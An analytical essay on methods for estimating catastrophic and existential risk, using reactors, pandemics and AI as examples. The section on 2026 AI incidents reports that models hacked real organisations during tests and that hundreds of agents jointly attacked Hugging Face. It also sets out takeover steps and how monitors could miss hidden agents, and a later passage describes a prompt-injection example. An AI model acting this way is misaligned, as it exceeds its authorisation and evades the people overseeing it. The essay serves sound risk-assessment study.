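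Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the bound against other records. The highest extinction rate they found for a typical mammal species was 1.8 per million years, well below 1 in 87,000 a year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every six million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, which would exceed the strictest bound if every eruption caused extinction. But people in South Africa thrived through the biggest eruption of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. Eruptions big enough to be linked with mass extinctions happen only once every 20 to 30 million years.

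The bound applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. If the rate of extinction risk has changed, survival so far limits its average over that period but not how high it may rise afterwards. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, so nearly all of the 200,000 years passed without them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war in 1962. If the chance of war that year was one in three, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk for that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but accept that this relies far more on speculation.

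The bound still helps with hazards that are partly natural. A claim that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year implies that modern conditions, such as air travel, have raised the natural risk by a factor of at least 14, or at least 870 if the tighter bound is right. One can then ask whether such an increase is plausible. This check doesn't work for AI, because there was never a natural risk from AI to compare against.

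### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Some hazards have caused many small disasters but no existential ones. An analyst can assume that the sizes of these disasters follow a mathematical distribution, fit it to the recorded events, and use it to estimate how often much larger ones occur. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and for the strength of solar flares, and an exponential distribution for deaths in influenza pandemics.

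Under a power law, the share of events that are at least as large as x is:

P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest size the law covers, and α controls how fast large events become rare. Each tenfold increase in size divides the share by 10^α, so events ten times as large are ten times as rare if α is 1, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5.

Suppose one disease outbreak in ten kills at least a million people. Under a power law with α = 0.5, about one outbreak in 900 would kill at least eight billion. The share would be about one in 2,200 with α = 0.6 and one in 80,000 with α = 1. Under an exponential distribution, each additional million deaths makes an outbreak ten times as rare, so the share would be one in 10^8000. All four models give the same share of outbreaks that kill at least a million people. Records of outbreaks that killed two or three million might show which model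 fits best in that range, but they could not show that the same model holds up to eight billion.

There are good reasons to doubt that a power law fitted to smaller outbreaks would hold for extinction. A power law has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to more deaths than there are people. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live. Isolated groups might escape a disease that killed billions, making extinction less likely than the law predicts. Or the collapse of farming and medicine after the first billion deaths might kill many of the survivors, making extinction more likely. The fitted distribution does not include either effect.

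The causes of small disasters can also change. Beard and colleagues mention improving laboratory safety, which would make old records overstate the risk of accidents, and crowded cities and factory farms, which would make them understate the risk of pandemics. They also quote a researcher named Love, who compared his own estimate for extreme geomagnetic storms with an earlier one and could conclude only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

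The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has used AI's record of small failures to predict further failures, although without estimating their probability. Extrapolating from that record to an existential catastrophe would require a scale that covers both. Influenza pandemics can be compared by death toll because mild and severe ones both kill people through infection. But an AI system taking control of a country's infrastructure is a different kind of event from a chatbot giving bad medical advice, so even many cases of bad advice are weak evidence about a takeover.

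### The anthropic shadow

A record of deadly events may have another defect, because people can only study a past that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it makes natural catastrophes look rarer than they are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a disaster had wiped out humanity or its ancestors, nobody would be here to record it.
2. Everyone who studies the record therefore lives in a history without such a disaster.
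3. These histories tend to contain fewer dangerous events than the underlying chance would lead one to expect, because every dangerous event is another opportunity to die out.
4. An estimate from the record is therefore too low, and the deadlier the event, the greater the error.

Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 have survivors. Observers on only 50 of these 550 planets, or 1 in 11, would find an eruption in their planet's past. The true chance, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no observers would find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history deserves no confidence at all as a guide to events that would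 certainly wipe out humanity.

They use this to attack a well-known argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who reasoned that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has survived more energetic natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years. According to Ćirković and colleagues, this survival doesn't show that the risk is low, because anyone alive to check would find that the Earth had survived, however high the risk was. They are less worried about hazards that can be studied elsewhere. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and those explosions would not have killed anyone on Earth.

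Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but denies that the fourth step follows. The calculation starts from the true chance and works out what survivors will probably see. Someone studying a geological record has to do the reverse and work out the true chance from what they see. Thomas argues that the survival of life is then itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and that Ćirković and colleagues leave this evidence out.

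We can separate the two pieces of evidence. Suppose a planet's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which its inhabitants survived. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. We can then compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

Life would last all eleven periods on about 0.14% of planets under the first hypothesis and about 39% under the second, so the existence of observers favours the lower chance by a factor of about 281. Among planets with survivors, 39% would have exactly one eruption in their record under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second, so finding exactly one favours the higher chance by a factor of 3.9. Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by a factor of 72 (281 divided by 3.9).

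A direct calculation gives the same answer. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, with none of them fatal, is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Here p is the chance of an eruption in each period, q is the chance of surviving one, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods. The last term, q^k, doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when we compare two values of p. The rest is the ordinary formula for tossing a biased coin. With a long enough record, people should become confident that the true chance is close to the observed frequency, and they don't have to correct for their own survival.

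Thomas thinks a misleading analogy makes the anthropic shadow seem convincing. If you fish with a net that has six-inch holes and catch only large fish, you learn nothing about how many small ones are in the pond. But if someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it, the holes would be strong evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any. In the same way, human existence is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

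He also imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is safe from eruptions and who studies the Earth's record from there. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, so she is able to observe fatal eruptions and should estimate their chance from the frequency she sees. Jack, an Earthling with the same record, has no further relevant evidence, so he should reach the same estimate.

Thomas's argument has one contested premise, which is that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Philosophers who study anthropic reasoning, or what one can infer from one's own existence, disagree about when that is right. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an informal essay, also concludes that the simple use of frequencies is probably sound, though its author admits to a high chance of having missed something. The cancellation in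 the formula is a strong point in Thomas's favour, because anyone who wants to keep the correction must explain why Jack and Jill should disagree.

The dispute over selection effects makes little difference to estimates of natural extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. When science developed by chance at a constant rate, selection effects less than doubled their upper bounds on the risk. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so early, and would therefore have a short history. The bound fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, but they found that implausible. Thomas thinks even their small correction is unnecessary.

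This disagreement makes almost no difference for AI either. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, four years without extinction by AI are no evidence about its probability, and if Thomas is right, they support only an upper bound of 53% a year. Ćirković and colleagues' argument would not apply to permanent disempowerment, which would leave people alive to record it.

### Learning from near misses

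A short record becomes more informative if it includes events that nearly led to a disaster. Beard and colleagues describe an argument by Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, that analysts should count such events because very rare disasters will usually be missing from the record. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. In 100 years of data there is a 67% chance of finding no impact, and someone who looked only at impacts would probably think the risk was lower than it is. If they also had records of asteroids that passed close by, they would have more evidence about the risk.

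If 40 of these asteroids came within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during the century, we could estimate the impact rate even if none of them hit. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times its area, so, if we ignore gravity, about one in 100 of the asteroids that cross it should hit. Forty asteroids therefore imply 0.4 expected impacts per century, or 0.004 a year, which is the correct rate.

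The general formula is:

expected accidents = number of precursors × chance that each one escalates

A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to an accident. If some precursors are more dangerous than others, analysts can estimate the expected number of accidents by adding up each precursor's chance of leading to one. For example, when a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, engineers can use an event tree, a branching diagram of what could happen next, to work out how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail as well. A hundred such events with an average 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident would imply 0.1 expected accidents, even if every plant shut down safely.

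Geometry determines the chance that a close asteroid pass becomes an impact. Engineers can estimate the equivalent chance for a reactor incident from the plant's design and test records for pumps and generators. Without such information, a count of near misses cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several events that look like precursors to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages without permission, according to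 the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR, an AI research institute, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

These disclosures describe four incidents. Suppose a fifth has gone unreported. If each of the five had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escalating into an existential catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.0005. If each had a 1 in 100 chance, it would be 0.05. The first figure would be a modest risk for a single year, and the second would be an emergency.

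The difference grows over time. If five incidents occurred every year until 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4% with the lower escalation chance and about 98% with the higher one. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and expects it to arise from incidents like these at this rate, is implicitly assuming that each incident has about a 1 in 3,500 chance of escalating, and a reader could reasonably ask why they chose that figure.

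Even the number of precursors is uncertain. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, since that many agents took part. But the agents were working together, so their chances of escalating were not independent, and multiplying the risk by 700 would be wrong. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which is about one case in 47,000 runs. A company that never reviewed its tests would report no incidents and could be just as dangerous.

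The rate may also change. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. More capable agents could also be more dangerous once an incident starts, in which case both numbers in the formula would rise.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives a personal view of how serious the attack was in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She compares it with cases six months earlier in which single AI agents had cheated on tests, and writes that, measured from there, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Putting 50% into the formula would be a mistake, because Cotra's figure describes how far events have moved towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. A patient can be halfway through the stages of a fatal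 disease and still be almost certain to recover, if treatment nearly always works at the next stage.

Cotra also describes, more usefully, what would still have to happen. Agents would have to establish a lasting hidden presence inside an AI company and draw newer and more capable models into the group. The company would have to hand over so much work that the agents controlled it, and governments and armed forces would have to depend on AI systems enough for the agents to seize power. If each of these four steps has a 10% chance given the previous ones, the chance of escalation is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 32% chance, it is about 1 in 100. So two people whose estimates differ by a factor of about three at each step would differ by a factor of about 100 overall.

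Splitting the probability into parts this way makes the disagreement easier to discuss, but it doesn't supply a number for each part. Beard and colleagues report that Martin Hellman similarly estimated the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four events. He openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist, which shows how much such a calculation can depend on the choice of evidence.

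The outcomes of past incidents are not enough to determine how likely an AI incident is to escalate into a catastrophe. None of the five did, but the 95% upper bound on the chance of escalation is still about 45%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100 would take about 300 harmless incidents, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The incidents would also have to be comparable, although the systems involved will keep changing. The same evidence can be used to argue for or against trusting existing safeguards, since every known incident ended without disaster but the incidents still happened.

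Evidence about the earlier steps would help more. Companies could record how long each incident went unnoticed, which safeguard stopped it, and whether the agents had got past others first. They could also run controlled tests that give an agent a chance to hide or copy itself after it has broken a rule in a simulated network, and measure how often it does so and how often monitors catch it. If agents hid in 5% of these tests and monitors missed 10% of the ones that hid, the chance of the first step would be about 0.5%. That figure would apply only to systems and safeguards similar to those in the tests, and agents might behave differently if they recognised a test. Cotra also warns that future agents could cover their tracks better, so a fall in reported incidents would not necessarily mean that the danger had fallen.

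The later steps have no comparable tests. No company can run a trial in which governments come to depend on AI systems they cannot replace, and then count how often the systems seize power. The probabilities of those steps have to come from a causal model or somebody's judgement.

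## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

An event that has never happened may consist of steps that have, and a causal model can combine the frequencies of those steps to estimate the event's probability. Suppose a hospital has never had a total blackout. It loses mains power in about one year out of five, and any one of its three diesel generators could run the whole building. In tests, each generator fails to start 10% of the time. The hospital can use the rates of mains failures and failed starts to estimate its chance of a blackout.

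A fault tree starts from the failure, in this case the blackout, and works back to the combinations of events that would cause it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the technique to Bell Labs, where engineers developed it in 1962 for American ballistic missiles. The events in the tree meet at gates. At an AND gate, all the events below must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For two independent events with probabilities a and b, an OR gate gives:

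1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is close to a + b when both are small.

The hospital's tree has an OR gate at the top. A blackout happens if the main switchboard burns out, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, or if the mains fail and no generator starts. The second route is an AND gate with four events, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002. With the switchboard, the total is about 0.0003 a year, or one blackout in 3,300 years, which is too rare to measure by waiting for blackouts.

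An event tree runs forwards from one event, such as a mains failure, and branches each time something can work or fail. The first generator starts in 90% of mains failures, the second takes over in 9% and the third in 0.9%. In the remaining 0.1%, the building has no power. Each path is a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, with its own probability and its own damage, such as how long patients wait for power. Analysts often use an event tree to set out the sequence and fault trees to calculate the probability at each branch.

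### Safeguards that fail together

The chance of 0.001 that all three generators fail is right only if they fail independently. Suppose they share a fuel tank, and on 5% of occasions the fuel is contaminated and none of them will start. Each generator still fails 10% of the time overall, so with clean fuel it must fail with a probability q for which 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10. That makes q 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is then:

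0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501

This is fifty times the original figure, and it raises the risk of a blackout from once in 3,300 years to about once in 100. Engineers call the contaminated fuel a common cause. Staff can't detect it from the log if they test the generators on different days, because each one fails 10% of the time whether or not they share a weakness. To find it, they would have to test the generators together or look in the tank.

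An analyst who knows about the fuel can add it to the fault tree as another event. A Bayesian network makes such links easier to represent. It has a variable for the fuel and one for each generator, with arrows from the fuel to the generators. Every variable comes with a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for each state of the variables that point to it. The tables for the hospital come to very little:

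| State of the fuel | Chance of this state | Chance that a given generator fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 5% | 100% |
| Clean | 95% | 5.3% |

The network can also update its probabilities as evidence comes in. Before a mains failure, the odds that the fuel is contaminated are 1 to 19. A failed start is 19 times as likely with contaminated fuel as with clean, so if the first generator fails, Bayes' rule makes the odds even. The chance that the second will fail rises from 10% to 53%. If the second fails too, the chance that the third will fail rises to 95%. Someone who assumed the failures were independent would still put that chance at 10%.

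A full table for four yes-or-no variables needs 15 separate probabilities. This network needs only seven because we assume that nothing except the fuel links the generators. If the same careless mechanic also services all three, the network needs another arrow, and without it the answer will again be too low.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers were arguing about common causes of failure well before they had a full model of a reactor accident. In the late 1960s, they disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as an interruption to its water supply. According to Wellock, General Electric put the odds of such an accident at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, thought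 the shutdown system would fail about once in every thousand times it was needed. He had allowed for the possibility that an electrical fire, or a manufacturing defect in every copy of a part, could disable all the backups at once. A defect like this had already disabled shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

The commission then paid for a much larger analysis, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The work took three years, and the commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study used event trees to follow thousands of possible accidents from an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees to estimate the probability that each system would fail. The analysts had no record of whole systems failing, so they used data on pumps,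 pipes and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate how many people would die.

The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for 100 reactors. Most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. The study put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would soon kill 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many in the United States. It gave the uncertainty on its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

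American reactors of these types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. The 3/T rule for records with no events gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% per reactor-year on the core-melt rate. That is about 300 times the study's estimate, so nearly all of the reassurance came from the model rather than from the operating record.

In 1977, the NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and a clear advance on earlier work. But they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. The study had handled common-cause failures badly, and they doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to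 the risk. Both faults would make the estimate too low. But the study's analysts had also often chosen cautious values and given no credit for operators improvising in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high.

The Reactor Safety Study admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents complete but considered it unlikely that an important one was missing. Lewis and colleagues replied that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that the analyst has to show with reasonable assurance that the missing paths contribute little to the risk. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a risk was well below the limit set by experience.

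The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or requirements, as long as they took account of the criticisms.

Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Before Rasmussen's study, many officials had assumed that the danger was a huge pipe break or a burst reactor vessel, and that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Wellock reports that Rasmussen's team was surprised to find that the largest risks came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had complained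 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

### Predicted and observed accidents

People can now check the estimate of 1 in 20,000 against several more decades of reactor operation. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a statistical analysis called *How safe is nuclear power?*, summarized in *Nuclear security* (2016), counted past core melts and estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years. This rate is 5.4 times the earlier estimate and just outside its stated range. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so the analysts used data compiled by the *Guardian* and an academic. They found little or no sign that operators had learned from earlier accidents.

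A rate calculated soon after a disaster tends to be too high, because the disaster prompted the calculation. Commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If only the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count, the rate is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, or three times the study's estimate. At the study's rate, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been 8%. One tsunami led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting melted reactors instead of sites raises the observed rate to one per 4,000 reactor-years, although three meltdowns with the same cause are not independent evidence.

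Defenders of the estimate can object that it covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, and the predicted rate implied about a one in five chance of at least one in that time. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, distinguishes global statistics, which use accidents to whole plants, from risk assessments, which use specific scenarios and evidence about components. Global statistics pool plants that may have little in common, while a risk assessment can reflect a particular plant's design but may leave something out.

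An early report also argued that the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on reviews by the power industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average figures were probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low. It agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13.

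The later record is compatible with the study being roughly right or several times too optimistic. It doesn't fit very well with the suggestion that the figures were 12 times too high, and it fits much worse with the old assumption of one accident per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be less than 1 in 700,000. *Time to refocus Asias nuclear debate* (2014) points out that even if all of the world's 438 reactors had met the usual safety goals, people should still have expected about three core-damage accidents a century.

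Experience also improved the models. A later NRC study of five plants mentions pump-seal failures, links between supposedly separate systems, and common causes of failure that analysts had not fully recognised in 1975. Analysts had also found new ways for operators to rescue a plant during an accident. Even so, the NRC advised caution about any estimated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year.

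For the Space Shuttle, the comparison is simpler, because NASA flew one basic design 135 times. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles, or about one in every 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate and less than one in a million under the managers'.

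*Challenger* also shows how a backup can fail for the same reason as the part it protects. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The launch morning was very cold, and the cold stiffened both seals. Multiplying their failure rates would have wrongly treated the failures as independent, the same mistake the hospital made with its generators.

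### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

Reactor models contain thousands of events, but a chain of two can produce even larger disagreements. In the early 2010s, some virologists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who criticized this work, and Ron Fouchier, who did some of it, used the same chain to estimate the risk that it would start a pandemic. A laboratory worker has to catch the virus, and the infection then has to get past the remaining precautions and spread. For example, if a laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, and an infection has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance that the laboratory starts a pandemic is 0.01% per year.

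*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such experiments, quotes both results. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Fouchier estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years. Their range is about 3 million to 33 million times higher than his figure, and the gap of over seven orders of magnitude is measured from the top of that range.

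The two sides used the same data on laboratory infections but disagreed about how far those data applied to Fouchier's experiments and how much his safety precautions reduced the risk. Fouchier had a reasonable case for some reduction, because data that include less careful laboratories would overstate the risk in a very careful one. But a 33-million-fold reduction requires the equivalent of between seven and eight independent precautions that each cut the risk by a factor of ten.

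Precautions against infection could easily share a weakness. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't report it, take antiviral drugs or go into isolation, so one oversight defeats three safeguards. Suppose that in one case out of 1,000, something defeats all the extra precautions together. They can then reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000 at most, however many there are. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate would fall to 1 in 10 million a year, still more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. (An estimate as low as his also leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.)

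The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later made a far more detailed assessment for the US government. It put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That range isn't directly comparable with a figure for one laboratory, but it is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by two of the firm's staff, then called for more basic research on laboratory safety. Better data on how often particular precautions fail, separately and together, would narrow the dispute more than another calculation with the same inputs.

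Martin Hellman's four-step chain for nuclear war lacks data at a different point. The Cuban crisis of 1962 is at least one precedent, so the historical record gives some guide to how often such crises occur. But no crisis has yet led two nuclear powers to fire nuclear weapons at each other, so analysts have to use judgement to estimate the chance that a first use would grow into an all-out war.

### What the methods can settle

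Even a model that gives the wrong total can help people choose between safeguards. Suppose the hospital can afford either a fourth generator on the same fuel tank or a separate tank for one of the three it already has. With a 5% chance of contaminated fuel, the fourth generator leaves the chance that every generator fails at about 5%, while the separate tank cuts it to about 0.5%. If the chance of contamination is really 2%, the original model overstated the danger by more than a factor of two, but the separate tank is still a much better purchase. The fourth generator is the better choice only if contamination happens on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 occasions.

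The hospital can make this decision without knowing its true risk of a blackout. For the same reason, the NRC could sensibly reject the Reactor Safety Study's overall estimate and still let its staff use the study for comparisons. But a comparison goes wrong if the model omits something that affects one option more than the other. A hospital that had never considered fuel would buy the fourth generator and calculate that the risk from failed starts had fallen by a factor of ten.

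To trust the total as well, an analyst needs a nearly complete list of the ways the system can fail. For a reactor, physics helps limit the list. The Reactor Safety Study could argue that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and that the physical processes that could melt it were known. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet specify the failures of advanced AI systems in this way.

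The analyst also needs failure rates for the parts, measured under conditions like those of the accident. A pump that has started in 999 of 1,000 routine tests may do much worse during a flood. Someone also has to look for anything that could make several parts fail at once, usually by inspecting the system, because records for separate parts don't show it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect this dependence between failures. When failure data are missing, an analyst can still draw the tree and state upper and lower limits for the probability of each branch. Lewis and colleagues recommended this for reactors, without pressing analysts to put a number on what nobody could quantify.

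## Quantitative risk models for advanced AI

Researchers drew fault trees for an AI catastrophe long before anyone had data to put in them. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI system significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They assume that people would first build a "seed AI" that could improve its own software or hardware, and that it would go on improving until it could dominate the world. In their tree, the catastrophe happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

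1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to these conditions because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree is still useful for finding places to intervene. For example, a board that reviews risky research could affect the second condition, and funding for safety research could affect the fourth.

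Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the conditions in their fault tree combine. Developers could try to make a system's goals safe before launch, or correct them while the system improves itself. If either measure is enough on its own, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the tree needs an AND gate. If safety requires both measures, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the tree needs an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate. A more precise estimate of the 30% would do little to narrow that gap.

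In the model, losing control to a superintelligence does not count as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe would need a different tree, because a superintelligence with safe goals might still leave people with no way to take back control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to a chain of premises like this one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity as a result. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

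| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced capabilities | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
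| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers catastrophe very likely, calls the main danger of such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he reached by giving Trump a 50% chance at each of six hurdles. But a candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and small errors at each step greatly change the product. If Carlsmith's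 doubts about each premise were half as large, so that 65% became 82.5% and 40% became 70%, his result would be 29%.

The defence of the method is that the multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are. This particular catastrophe requires every premise to be true, and someone who gives a single overall figure may forget how much has to happen. One way to test for bias is to list instead what has to go right for humanity to stay in control. Someone who lists six requirements and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones are met, implies a 74% chance of losing control. If the same person reached 5% with Carlsmith's premises, at least one set of judgements needs to change.

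Omitted routes can make an estimate too low even if every number in the chain is right. Carlsmith's premises do not cover terrorists who use AI to make a pathogen, or a gradual handover of power to systems that never seek it, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. Barrett and Baum added "other" branches to their tree for routes they had not thought of, like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, but AI has no operating record from which to estimate the probability of those branches. Long lists can make the total too high. An assessor who gives 0.2% to each of fifty far-fetched routes, out of reluctance to write zero, will end up with a total of nearly 10%.

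### Searching for hazards, then rating them in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework focused on finding routes to harm that other assessments miss. It sorts the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as biochemistry), affordances (such as internet access) and impact domains (the parts of society or nature that could be harmed). Assessors take one characteristic at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing something well, such as planning a cyberattack, and from doing something badly, such as misunderstanding a safety rule. They also look at combinations, because a system with strong reasoning, detailed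 cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access might plan an attack that it could not manage without all three.

The assessors then trace each hazard step by step to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker hides instructions in a document and plants it in the library that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from the assistant's ability to take in documents, or backwards from the leak.

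Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors rate the harm on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and choose a band of odds for its likelihood. They prefer bands because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. But wide bands become much wider when assessors multiply them. If each of three successive steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of completing all three could be from one in a million to one in a thousand.

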